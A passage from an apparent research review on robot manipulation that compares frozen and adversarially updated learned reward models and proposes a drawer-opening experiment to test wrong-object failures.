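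Researchers have tested only parts of this comparison on manipulation. VICE's classifier did better in simulation when it was updated than when it was frozen, but updating the success-probability reward on a real arm gave no clear advantage over keeping it fixed. Xu and Denil found that fixed rewards were too generous and adversarial ones too strict on the same simulated arm, but the two kinds of model learned from different data, so updating alone does not explain the difference.

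Luo and colleagues froze every learned reward they used, so wrong-object failures remain untested under an adversarially updated reward. A direct test would train the same drawer policy against a discriminator that keeps updating, and count how often the policy opens each drawer. The discriminator might not learn to rely on the drawers, since lighting or small differences in arm motion could be enough to identify the expert.
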